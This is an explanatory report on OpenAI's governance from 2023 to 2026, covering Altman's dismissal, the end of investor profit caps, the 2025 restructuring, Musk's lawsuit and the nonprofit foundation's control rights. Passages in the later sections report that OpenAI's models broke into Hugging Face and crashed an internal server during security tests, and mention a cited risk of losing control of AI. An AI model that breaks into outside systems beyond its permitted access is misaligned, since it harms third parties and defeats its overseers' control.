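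Microsoft's offer also changed what the board could achieve by holding out. In their letter, staff complained that the directors had told executives that allowing OpenAI to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". This was a defensible reading of the Charter, since the directors owed their duty to humanity and not to the company. If the researchers had scattered and the models had gone unused, destroying OpenAI might have slowed a technology the directors thought dangerous. But with Microsoft hiring, the same people would probably have built the same technology outside the directors' control, at a company with no nonprofit board and no limit on its shareholders' returns.

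**The directors said little about their reasons.** Before the vote, they told almost nobody except their lawyers. Toner said that if Altman had suspected anything, he would have done everything in his power to stop them. That justifies secrecy only until the dismissal. Staff wrote in their letter that "despite many requests for specific facts", the board had never given any written evidence. Murati also pressed the directors for a fuller justification. Hoffman, who sat on Microsoft's board, called around looking for a clear offence such as embezzlement or sexual harassment, and found none.

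The board had evidence in Sutskever's memos and the executives' screenshots. Publishing it could have exposed the people who had complained, including Murati. She told The New Yorker that she had shared what she was seeing with the board and stood by it, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*. But the directors could still have given staff a summary without names, closer to what Toner said on the podcast six months later. McCauley testified that the board meanwhile heard reports that Altman and Brockman were calling employees and telling them there had been "an evil coup".

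**The directors had not prepared a successor.** In their announcement they wrote that they expected a "seamless transition" and had "the utmost confidence" in Murati. Two days later they replaced her. Murati shared many of their complaints, but they had appointed her without making sure that she supported the dismissal. They also approached Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, about leading OpenAI and merging the two companies, and he declined. At least two other executives reportedly turned down the job before Shear accepted it.

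Murati backed Altman because she thought OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Sutskever told the court he changed sides to try to save the company from destruction. Neither said the complaints about Altman were false. They thought losing him this way would do more harm than keeping him, and the board had no trusted successor who might have persuaded them otherwise.

### Did money override the mission?

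Some observers concluded that commercial pressure defeated the dismissal. Chowdhury, in *How to Build Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that OpenAI looked even more like a for-profit company after the crisis, with a board much like that of any other technology start-up. A good deal of evidence supports this view. The staff had valuable financial claims to protect, the firm buying those claims campaigned for Altman, and the company that could employ everyone was OpenAI's largest investor. The 2019 structure denied investors a vote but did not stop them from putting heavy pressure on a board that defied them.

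The other explanation is that the directors had a legitimate power and used it badly. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is one of a nonprofit board's most important jobs, and that the board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission. Musk's lawyers paid him $1,500 an hour, but this part of his testimony is uncontroversial. WilmerHale also accepted that the directors had the discretion to act. The staff's letter also supports this explanation. Its first complaint is about "the process through which you terminated Sam Altman", and most of the rest concerns missing evidence, bad faith and the treatment of Murati.

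People who want to protect the value of their shares may well prefer to write about process. But the board did make mistakes, and through them it lost the two people it most needed, Murati and Sutskever, who had supplied much of the case against Altman. If the directors had secured Murati's support in advance, explained themselves on the first day and given Altman a chance to respond, some senior staff would probably have stood by them, and the share of staff who signed the letter might not have approached 97%. A slower process would also have been risky, because it would have given Altman time to organise against them.

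Even if the board had handled the dismissal better, employees would still have had a share sale at stake, and Microsoft could still have hired anyone who wanted to leave. The board's mistakes best explain why the revolt was fast and nearly unanimous, while money and Microsoft's offer explain why the directors could not wait it out. A clumsy dismissal at an ordinary charity might have lost the directors some goodwill, but OpenAI could have lost nearly all of its staff within a week.

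The directors won some concessions when they gave in. Staff had demanded that all of them resign, but D'Angelo stayed. Altman and Brockman returned without their board seats, and Altman accepted the review. Toner later said that employees had heard the only options were Altman's immediate return with a board of his choosing or the destruction of the company, and that the final agreement was neither.

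### The new board

On 29 November, Altman and Taylor confirmed the new directors in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board* and announced that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on the board. Altman wrote that OpenAI had lost no employees or customers. In March 2024, after WilmerHale finished its review, the board added three directors and gave Altman his seat back.

| Date | Directors |
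|---|---|
| Before 17 November 2023 | Altman, Brockman (chair), D'Angelo, McCauley, Sutskever, Toner |
| After the dismissal | D'Angelo, McCauley, Sutskever, Toner |
| After Altman's return | Taylor (chair), D'Angelo, Summers |
| March 2024 | Taylor (chair), Altman, D'Angelo, Desmond-Hellmann, Seligman, Simo, Summers |

Sue Desmond-Hellmann had run the Gates Foundation, Nicole Seligman had been Sony's general counsel, and Fidji Simo was chief executive of the grocery-delivery company Instacart. The board also strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy, set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline and created a committee on mission and strategy.

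The new directors knew much more about running large organisations than their predecessors did. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until late 2024, testified that she worried they did not have "the same kind of safety experience". Of the four people who had voted to dismiss Altman, only D'Angelo was still a director.

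## How the profit caps were removed, 2024 to 2025

In autumn 2024 OpenAI needed investors who could put in billions of dollars at a time. Many of them disliked the caps on their returns, and they had been nervous since the board fired Altman a year earlier. OpenAI set out to end both the caps and the nonprofit's control. By autumn 2025 it had removed the caps, but the nonprofit still controlled the company.

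### Money with a deadline

On 2 October 2024 OpenAI announced that it had raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. Thrive Capital led the round, and Microsoft, Nvidia and SoftBank took part. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, OpenAI told investors that it would become a more traditional for-profit company within two years, and that the nonprofit would keep a minority stake but lose control.

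Axios' *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in largest VC round ever* (2024) reports that the investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI missed the deadline. The business newsletter The Peak, citing documents that the New York Times had seen, wrote that the investment would turn into debt. Either way, OpenAI would have owed $6.6 billion to investors who had expected to become shareholders. It was on course to lose about $5 billion that year on revenue of $3.7 billion, so it could have repaid them only by borrowing or finding other investors.

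SoftBank also made part of its much larger 2025 investment conditional on a restructuring. According to Obsolete, investors in the two rounds could reportedly reclaim a total of $26.6 billion. Subtracting $6.6 billion for the first round leaves $20 billion for the second.

The nonprofit's directors had no duty to investors and could in principle have kept the old structure indefinitely. After October 2024, keeping it would have cost OpenAI billions of dollars. OpenAI had agreed to this penalty itself, and its managers could now cite the restructuring deadline to anyone who asked them to slow down.

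### The plan of December 2024

On 27 December OpenAI (2024) published a plan to turn the capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation (PBC) with ordinary shares. The PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would receive shares at a value set by independent financial advisers, and would hire staff to do charitable work in health care, education and science.

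OpenAI argued that it needed more capital than it had imagined, and that investors providing that much wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". It also argued that the nonprofit's shares would make it one of the best-funded nonprofits in history. Under the existing structure, it said, the board could not "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission". The 2019 agreement was meant to impose that limit, and every investor had accepted under it that the mission came before returns.

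The argument about capital is stronger. Fortune (2024) noted that some potential investors may have turned OpenAI down because of its structure and the cap. OpenAI had just closed the largest venture-capital round in history with the caps still in place, but it did so by promising to change the structure. The round therefore doesn't show how much investors would have paid for a stake with permanently capped returns.

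Altman also wanted to make the company independent of the nonprofit's board to reassure investors alarmed by the events of November 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI scuttles for-profit transformation* (2025). OpenAI left this motive out of its post.

OpenAI also wrote in the post that in 2019 it had hoped to make a return only after it had built safe AGI. By 2020, it admitted, it could not raise more money without showing that its technology could earn revenue sooner, so "we built our first product."

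### The campaign against the plan

Musk, who was already suing OpenAI, opposed the conversion in court. In February 2025 he and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI, but the board turned them down.

The bid still made it harder for OpenAI to buy out the nonprofit cheaply. Press reports in January had put the nonprofit's planned stake at about $30 billion. A charity must get fair value for what it gives up, and directors who had just refused $97.4 billion would have struggled to persuade a regulator that $30 billion was fair. The comparison is imperfect because Musk ran a competing company and stood to gain from disrupting the plan whether or not he expected to win.

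In April 2025, former OpenAI employees, civil-society leaders and Nobel laureates signed an open letter titled "Not For Private Gain". Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee, led the effort. The letter argued that no price could compensate the nonprofit for losing control of a company that might build AGI. An ordinary charity can sell a building and spend the money on its work, but OpenAI's nonprofit existed to make sure that AGI benefited humanity, and controlling the company was its main means of doing that. With $30 billion it could pay for hospitals and schools, but it could not use the money to stop the release of a dangerous model.

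OpenAI's answer, in effect, was that the nonprofit's control is worth little if the company can't afford to stay at the frontier. This is a serious point, and the Charter made a similar one in 2018. But it is a better argument for giving investors better terms than for removing the nonprofit's control, and OpenAI later improved the terms without removing that control.

The campaigners could not stop the conversion themselves, so they appealed to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathleen Jennings and Rob Bonta. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware and headquartered in California, and attorneys general oversee charities in their states. According to Obsolete, either could have blocked the plan.

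### The reversal and the final terms

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI dropped the plan to end nonprofit control. The board's chair, Bret Taylor, announced that the nonprofit would control the new public benefit corporation and own a large part of it. He and Altman both said that the board had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general (OpenAI, 2025).

Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, welcomed the decision but wrote that OpenAI would have looked principled if it had made the same commitment in December, and that it instead seemed to have been "dragged kicking and screaming". Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen thought keeping the existing arrangement was no victory, because it had already failed to protect the mission. Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) quotes him saying that OpenAI had "consistently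 led the industry in subordinating safety concerns" since November 2023.

Hedley wanted to know what nonprofit "control" would mean. In a second letter to the attorneys general, Not For Private Gain pointed out that the capped-profit company had a contractual duty to put the mission and the Charter above everything else. The public benefit corporation's directors would have no such duty by default, so the nonprofit could keep the power to choose them but lose the requirement that they put the mission and the Charter first.

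The attorneys general negotiated with OpenAI for another five months. They agreed not to object after OpenAI accepted 20 conditions, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025 with the approval of Microsoft, which received new terms. The table draws on the campaign's comparison of the three arrangements.

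| | Before October 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Nonprofit manages the company | Nonprofit has only a minority shareholder's rights | Nonprofit appoints the PBC's directors and can halt releases on safety grounds |
| Nonprofit's stake | About 2%, according to reports from 2023 | Reportedly $30 billion, or 9–19% | 26%, worth about $130 billion, and possibly more shares later |
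| Profits above the caps | All go to the nonprofit | No special claim | No special claim |

Most of the concessions that the attorneys general are known to have won concern control and oversight. None of the conditions that Not For Private Gain describes put a new limit on investors' returns. The nonprofit's stake grew from a reported $30 billion to $130 billion, but the company's valuation had roughly tripled since October 2024, and neither side has explained how the nonprofit's share was set at 26%.

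Investors got uncapped shares almost a year before the deadline they had set in October 2024, but the nonprofit kept control of the company. Obsolete had predicted in May 2025 that investors would give up their right to repayment in return for the end of the caps, and the outcome fits that prediction. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 with the nonprofit still in control, so the caps had probably been a bigger obstacle to investment than nonprofit control.

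### Altman's reason for ending the caps

Altman addressed the end of the caps in a single sentence of his May letter. He wrote that the caps suited a world with one dominant AGI effort but not one with many, so OpenAI would move to "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock".

If he meant that competition would keep OpenAI's profits below the caps, Obsolete's objection holds, because investors would have had little reason to want the caps removed.

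Altman's sentence makes more sense as a point about raising money. When one developer is far ahead, investors who want a share of AGI have to accept its terms. By 2025 they could buy uncapped shares in Anthropic or Musk's xAI instead. Even a small chance of reaching the cap made OpenAI's offer worse than its rivals' offers, and OpenAI needed hundreds of billions of dollars. Altman also told staff that PBCs had become the standard form for AGI laboratories.

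On this reading, the caps had become a handicap for OpenAI. That is a good reason for a company to want to remove them, but it does not explain why the public should receive less if OpenAI earned trillions after all. It also does not address the worry about incentives that Altman described in 2021, which remains even when OpenAI has more rivals.

### What the nonprofit exchanged

A simple model shows the trade. Let *V* be all the profit that OpenAI ever pays out, and let *K* be the most that everyone other than the nonprofit could have received under the caps. Under the old structure the nonprofit would have received

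*V* − *K*, or nothing if *V* is smaller than *K*.

With 26% of the ordinary shares, the nonprofit receives 0.26 × *V*. The two amounts are equal when 0.74 × *V* = *K*, or when *V* is about 1.35 times *K*. The nonprofit gains from the exchange if payouts are lower than that and loses if they are higher.

OpenAI never published *K*. Investor documents from 2023 implied a total of about $255 billion. If every cap rose by 20% a year from 2025, as press reports suggested for some of them, the total would pass $1 trillion after eight increases. The table uses both totals, in billions of dollars.

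| Total payouts (*V*) | Caps, *K* = 255 | Caps, *K* = 1,000 | 26% of shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 0 | 52 |
| 500 | 245 | 0 | 130 |
| 1,000 | 745 | 0 | 260 |
| 2,000 | 1,745 | 1,000 | 520 |
| 5,000 | 4,745 | 4,000 | 1,300 |

The nonprofit is worse off if total payouts exceed about $345 billion with a *K* of $255 billion, or about $1.35 trillion with a *K* of $1 trillion. Investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion in October 2025. Because they discount future profits, they must have expected total payouts well above $500 billion on average. By the investors' estimate, the nonprofit made a bad trade if *K* was $255 billion, and may have made one if *K* was $1 trillion.

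The main difference between the two claims is how much they pay in each outcome, which an average doesn't show. Suppose OpenAI has a 90% chance of paying out $300 billion and a 10% chance of paying out $6 trillion, and *K* is $1 trillion. Under the caps, the nonprofit gets nothing in the likely case and $5 trillion in the unlikely one, an average of $500 billion. With its shares, it gets $78 billion in the likely case and $1.56 trillion in the unlikely one, an average of about $226 billion. So it gives up more than half of its expected income in return for being almost sure of a large sum. Many charities would accept that trade, but this one was supposed to protect the public in the unlikely case, when a single company captures a large part of the world's income.

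The model uses the same *V* for both structures, and OpenAI's best defence is that *V* would have been lower under the caps. If investors had refused to fund a capped company, OpenAI would have had less computing power and probably lower profits. Take the row in which OpenAI pays out $2 trillion and the nonprofit's shares bring it $520 billion. With *K* at $1 trillion, the caps would have brought the nonprofit the same amount on payouts of $1.52 trillion, so it was right to give them up if keeping them would have cost OpenAI more than 24% of its profits. With *K* at $255 billion, the threshold rises to 61%. Nobody knows the true figure. It could easily be more than 24%, but a loss of more than 61% is hard to believe.

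Other omissions affect the result. The $255 billion excludes everyone who invested after 2023, whose caps would have raised *K*. The nonprofit's earlier stake of about 2% would have added a little to what it received under the caps. Its later 26% stake shrinks whenever OpenAI issues new shares. Microsoft's stake fell from about 27% to 24% in under a year. If the nonprofit's stake shrinks in proportion, to about 23%, the break-even point drops from 1.35 to 1.30 times *K*.

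Under the caps, the nonprofit might have waited decades for money, because investors would be paid first and OpenAI could reinvest its profits for as long as it liked. With shares, the nonprofit can raise money much sooner by selling them or borrowing against them. Taylor (2025) stressed this advantage in *Built to benefit everyone*, writing that the nonprofit had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". The nonprofit immediately committed $25 billion to health research and to protecting society against risks from AI.

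The nonprofit also received a warrant, which entitles it to additional shares if the PBC's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI has called the extra equity "significant" but has not disclosed the number of shares. If OpenAI pays out $5 trillion and *K* is $1 trillion, the nonprofit would need 80% of the company to match its claim under the caps, so the warrant would have to add 54 percentage points to its 26% stake.

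A tenfold rise in 15 years requires growth of almost 17% a year. *Not For Private Gain* raises the concern that this target gives the nonprofit a reason to favour speed when the public might need caution, and could bias the people who decide whether to release a model. The nonprofit's old claim also grew with OpenAI's profits, but it had no deadline.

The model does not include the value of control. The nonprofit used to manage the whole business and now has narrower powers. Anyone who agrees with the campaigners that control of an AGI company has no fair price will reject the exchange whatever the values of *V* and *K*.

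Published estimates don't show whether the nonprofit received as much as it gave up, because they measure different things. OpenAI's $130 billion is the market value of the new shares. The $30 billion reported in January 2025 was a proposed payment, and Musk's $97.4 billion was a rival's offer for the nonprofit. OpenAI says the shares and warrant make the nonprofit the largest single long-term beneficiary of its success. Not For Private Gain thinks the shares and warrant are unlikely to match the expected value of what the nonprofit gave up, and calls anything less a loss for the public. But the campaign did not estimate the caps' value, because OpenAI has not disclosed their details.

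### *Musk v. Altman*

Musk sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI in 2024. He claimed that his gifts of $38 million had created a charitable trust, a legal duty to use the money only for the purpose he gave it for, and that they had broken that trust by building a commercial company. He also claimed that they had unjustly enriched themselves and that Microsoft had helped OpenAI break the trust. He asked the court to award $150 billion to a charitable trust and undo the for-profit structure, according to Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*.

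Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers split the case into liability and remedies phases and limited the jury to an advisory role, as Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial* (2026) reports. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Gonzalez Rogers accepted their finding and dismissed the claims. She said that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding and that she had been prepared to dismiss the case on the spot.

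The verdict form told jurors to decide first whether each claim was filed too late and, if so, to skip the remaining questions about it. They therefore never decided whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, whether Altman and Brockman had broken it, whether the two men had unjustly enriched themselves, or whether Microsoft had helped. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* adds that they never reached OpenAI's "unclean hands" defence, that Musk had himself tried to hire away OpenAI's staff for a rival AI business.

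The time limit for suing was three years, so the jurors in effect found that Musk had grounds to sue by about 2021. OpenAI replaced the caps in October 2025, more than a year after he filed his suit. The verdict is not an endorsement of that exchange or of the 26% stake. Nor is it a narrow loss for Musk, since most legal analysts had thought his case weak, according to an analysis by Fortune's Jeremy Kahn that Goldman quotes.

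Musk called the verdict a "terrible precedent" and vowed to appeal, PBS reported. He could not appeal immediately because parts of his lawsuit were still before Gonzalez Rogers, and a losing party must normally wait until the court has decided the whole case. On 19 May his lawyers asked her for a separate final judgment on the claims she had dismissed, which would have let him appeal at once. By mid-October 2026 she had not issued one and Musk had not filed a notice of appeal, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*.

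The remaining claims concern competition. Musk and xAI allege that OpenAI and Microsoft shut out rivals through exclusive licences and computing contracts, and by restricting OpenAI's investors from funding its competitors. OpenAI did ask backers in the October 2024 round to avoid investing in rival start-ups. In June Gonzalez Rogers doubted that the claims could succeed, given the "fierce competition" in AI, but she asked both sides for fuller arguments. OpenAI has countersued for unfair competition and interference with its business. Musk's companies are also suing OpenAI in Texas over its ChatGPT deal with Apple. That case is due to go to trial on 15 March 2027, according to Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026).

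In July Gonzalez Rogers appointed a retired federal judge, R. David Proctor, to mediate in the California case. NDTV Profit's *Musk-Altman Judge Sends OpenAI Battle To Mediator* reports that she ordered both sides to send representatives with full authority to settle. The mediation covers every claim without a final judgment, including those Musk lost in May. If they settle, no appeals court will consider whether he sued too late.

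## What the nonprofit can do since October 2025

The OpenAI Foundation holds a special class of stock that would let it keep control of OpenAI Group PBC even if it sold all its ordinary shares. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), a six-page contract with OpenAI, contains most of the conditions that OpenAI accepted from the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists similar terms. The California contract also includes passages from the company's certificate of incorporation, the founding document that OpenAI filed in Delaware on 28 October 2025.

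### The special shares

Only the foundation holds Class N common stock. As long as it does, its board alone appoints the company's directors. The foundation can also remove directors without a particular reason or triggering event, since OpenAI says it can replace them "at any time". Aguilar and Bracy (2026) point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status* that this control is separate from the foundation's 26% stake. The foundation therefore keeps control when OpenAI issues new shares and the stake shrinks.

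The nonprofit may hold its control through a single share. *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation* reports that OpenAI authorised 17,870,000,001 shares of common stock. The one share beyond the round number is probably the Class N share, since Aguilar and Bracy also describe a single share.

The company needs the foundation's written approval for six kinds of decision:

- changing its corporate governance guidelines
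- changing its mission
- selling itself or its material assets
- issuing more Class N stock
- creating most kinds of new stock with a vote on directors
- changing its certificate or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the Class N holder

The foundation can use these vetoes only when the company proposes one of these changes. They do not cover product launches, sales targets, computing contracts, or ordinary fundraising rounds in which the new shares carry no vote on directors.

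Other shareholders may also have some say over directors. Both states' terms give the foundation the "sole" power to appoint directors but only "the power" to remove them. The veto over new voting stock also exempts some issues of Class B shares, an exemption that would make little sense if Class B holders could never vote on directors. But even if other shareholders could remove a director, only the foundation could choose the replacement.

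The foundation's board could give up these rights, because the contract lets it decide whether to relinquish the Class N stock. Investors would be most likely to press for that if OpenAI went public. Not For Private Gain (2026), the campaign that opposed the original conversion, has asked OpenAI to confirm that the foundation would keep its rights after a listing.

### The Safety and Security Committee

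The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation's board and oversees how all of OpenAI develops and deploys models. It can require safeguards or halt a release without a request from management, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. OpenAI promised California that a contract between the foundation and the company would give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

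Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. The chair cannot be a director of the company but can attend all its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

The power to hold back a model is the foundation's most useful power over products. Staff and investors would have much less reason to revolt than they did when Altman was dismissed in 2023, because everyone would keep their job.

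OpenAI has not published the contract or the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority, so outsiders cannot know how much "safety and security" covers. The foundation's board can change that authority, but it must tell California's attorney general before making any material change.

The committee's members are part-time directors who depend on the company for information. This dependence matters most before a release, when staff make many of the decisions. In the weeks before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, staff linked suspicious activity to a security test but advised that stopping it "was not required", according to Not For Private Gain. After the models crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI patched it and resumed such tests three days later. The committee's authority over "model development" probably allowed it to intervene, but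 OpenAI has not said whether anyone told the committee about the earlier problems.

### Mission first, but only on safety and security

On safety and security issues, the certificate requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest". This rule applies automatically whenever the board deals with such an issue. It should protect directors who delay a profitable model from a claim that they neglected the shareholders.

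A release date affects both revenue and safety, and OpenAI has not explained which decisions fall under the rule. The mission can also justify moving quickly. A director who accepts the Charter's case for staying at the cutting edge, or Altman's view that giving people ChatGPT fulfils the mission, could vote for an early release without considering shareholders' returns. This is a bigger gap than the rule's unclear scope, because clarifying the scope would not close it.

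Under the 2019 structure, which Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz (2024) analyse, the Charter came first in everything OpenAI LP did, including pricing and fundraising. The mission now has absolute priority only in decisions about safety and security. Most of the commercial pressure on OpenAI affects other decisions, such as whether to sell advertising or how much computing power to buy.

The company must still publish the Charter as the principles it will use to carry out its mission. Not For Private Gain asks OpenAI to say whether it still stands by the Charter's promise to assist a safety-conscious rival that comes close to AGI before OpenAI does.

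### What Delaware law requires

On all other matters, the company's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the stated public benefit and the interests of the people the company materially affects, as Delaware requires of any public benefit corporation. The law doesn't set the weight of each interest, and the board decides how to weigh them, as The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission* explains.

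Directors meet this duty if they are informed, have no personal interest in the decision, and reach a result that a person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve. A board that puts growth first can usually pass that test by recording that it considered the alternatives.

The law lets only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the shares challenge the balance in court. At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, that stake was worth about $17 billion. The foundation, Microsoft and perhaps a few other large investors could each sue alone. A user harmed by ChatGPT could sue over the injury but could not ask a court to enforce the company's public benefit obligations.

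If OpenAI lists its shares, the threshold for suing will fall to 2% or $2 million worth of stock, whichever is less. Many more investors could then sue, but this might not help the mission, because a shareholder could just as well complain that the directors had given too little weight to profit.

Delaware requires a public benefit corporation to report to its shareholders on its public benefit only every two years. California got OpenAI to promise an annual public report on its progress towards the mission. OpenAI had not published the first one by September 2026, though it was not yet late.

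The foundation's directors have a stricter duty. They must serve the mission and the public, and an attorney general can take them to court if they don't. Under Delaware law the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, and the Delaware Department of Justice says OpenAI's are "all of humanity".

### Notice to the attorneys general

The foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' written notice before it consents to:

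- a change of control of the company
- a change to the company's mission
- a material reduction in the rights of the Class N shares
- a move of either headquarters out of California

The notice must include all material facts, and an incomplete notice does not count. The attorney general can hire experts at the foundation's expense to review the proposal. Delaware gets advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance".

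An attorney general in either state who objects to a change can't veto it and would have to negotiate or go to court. One with other priorities could let the 21 days pass. OpenAI also doesn't have to notify either state before it releases a model, even a dangerous one. California may still learn of problems, because senior company staff must be available to meet with its attorney general's office every quarter, and some foundation directors must be available twice a year.

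California's contract has no end date, and OpenAI cannot withdraw from it on its own. Attorney General Rob Bonta also agreed not to object to the deal on the condition that OpenAI had given him accurate information and left out no material facts. If OpenAI turns out to have misled him, that will be a much stronger basis for reopening the deal than a complaint that OpenAI has become too commercial.

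### Nine directors on both boards

Nine of the foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance". It also means that most of the people who can remove the company's directors are company directors themselves. If a simple majority of six is enough, a removal would need support from at least four of the nine who sit on both boards.

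The business ties below are those that Not For Private Gain listed in September 2026, before Paul Christiano joined.

| Foundation directors | On the company's board? | Business ties |
|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor (chair) | Yes | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models |
| Sam Altman | Yes | OpenAI's chief executive; invests in its partners and suppliers |
| Adam D'Angelo | Yes | Runs Quora, a major customer through its Poe service |
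| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Yes | His investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion AI data-centre fund |
| David Vélez | Yes | Runs the bank Nubank, a customer |
| Robin Vince | Yes | Runs the bank BNY, a customer |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone, Nicole Seligman | Yes | None listed |
| Zico Kolter | Observer only | None listed |
| Paul Christiano | Observer only | Joined after the list |

OpenAI announced Vélez and Vince on 21 July 2026, the day it disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. A bank that buys OpenAI's software gains little from a rushed release, so Vélez and Vince have weaker ties to OpenAI than someone with a personal investment in one of its suppliers. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the restructuring, Altman and D'Angelo both own part of the chip maker Cerebras. OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras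 about two months after its agreement with California.

A majority of the company's directors must be independent, but the company's board decides who qualifies. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on their duties to each. The company's compliance chief provides this training with outside lawyers. LAist reports that OpenAI did not respond when the news site CalMatters asked about safeguards for the foundation's independence.

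Christiano joined the foundation's board and the committee on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before OpenAI's deadline to have a second director who was not on the company's board. *OpenAI Report Card* calls this the bare minimum. California's terms refer to a "current" director, and Christiano was new, but his appointment probably did more for independence than moving an existing director off the company's board would have. He led OpenAI's research on aligning AI with human intentions from 2017 to 2021, and later founded the Alignment Research Center. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he recuses himself from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

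Christiano wrote in his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 15% over the next three years. In the discussion below the statement, he wrote that he holds no OpenAI equity. That makes him better placed than most of his colleagues to object, but he and Kolter would need four more votes for a majority.

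### Money for grants, little visible staff for oversight

After OpenAI created its for-profit arm, the nonprofit's annual expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). Nadella testified that he knew of no full-time staff at the nonprofit before March 2026, and Kolter later confirmed that it made its first full-time hires only a few months before the trial. However, the nonprofit had made grants that Nadella did not know about, including $7.6 million in 2024.

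In March 2026 the foundation promised to give away at least $1 billion over the next year. It hired people to run its grant programmes, but Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone on the foundation's staff worked on overseeing the company. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

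The foundation can change this. The company must provide, free of charge, the staff, technology and other help the foundation reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides. If the committee lacks staff, its directors have either not asked for them or not insisted.

### The loss of "safely"

OpenAI dropped both "safely" and "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" from the mission in its tax filing for 2024. Alnoor Ebrahim, a Tufts University professor who studies nonprofit accountability, thought the change signalled that OpenAI was putting profits ahead of safety. Dagens' *OpenAI drops ‘safely’ from mission statement after for-profit restructuring* reports that OpenAI has said the wording evolved but the goal stayed the same.

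The edit did not change the directors' legal duties, because the nonprofit's legal purpose comes from its articles of incorporation. *An Open Letter*, a critique published by Not For Private Gain months before the new filing, quoted that purpose as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". The agreement with California kept the mission as written in the articles.

Ebrahim also argued that the change makes it harder to hold OpenAI's leaders accountable for safety. He has a point, because directors may consider only the mission on safety issues, and they now have to infer the importance of safety from the word "benefits". Delaware's officials made the same inference in 2025, when they described the mission as including "safe development and distribution". A director who wanted to delay a release could cite their description.

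### Appeals to regulators

EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 charities, unions and civic groups, has asked two regulators to intervene. In May 2026 it wrote to Bonta asking him to revisit his agreement in light of the evidence in *Musk v. Altman*. According to Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026), the coalition wanted an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets and a review of whether the foundation's governance protects them from conflicts of interest.

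In a letter to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the coalition also urged the agency to make OpenAI disclose the risks of its unusual governance before selling shares to the public, and to pause the listing or attach conditions to it until it had done so. Coalition members Aguilar and Bracy described the letter in July. They argued that a regulator or court might order the company to give the foundation more shares, because no independent appraiser had confirmed that 26% was fair. Delaware hired its own financial adviser, Moelis & Company, to analyse the deal, but the state's announcement gives no valuation.

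Some state attorneys general wrote to the SEC separately, as Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* reports. They were concerned that state pension funds would probably have to buy OpenAI's shares through pooled funds.

Aguilar and Bracy also say that California's attorney general responded to their public-records request by confirming an "ongoing investigation into OpenAI". *OpenAI Report Card* says his office has also announced an investigation of the Hugging Face incident. These accounts come from OpenAI's critics, and they don't establish whether the state is examining the terms of the restructuring or only the incident.

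### Has the foundation used its powers?

The clearest evidence is Kolter's testimony in May 2026. He said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models" and had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. According to Not For Private Gain's account of the testimony, he said there had been no pushback from the company.

These delays show that the committee can affect a release, but not how much pressure it is willing to apply. It has had its authority since September 2024, so some or all of the delays may have come before the restructuring. OpenAI has not said which models they involved or how long they lasted. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI said the committee would oversee the company's investigation.

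The foundation also used its Class N rights to appoint Vélez and Vince to the company's board. There is no public record of it removing a company director or vetoing any of the six kinds of decision. As of September 2026, it was not known to have done anything that required 21 days' notice to California.

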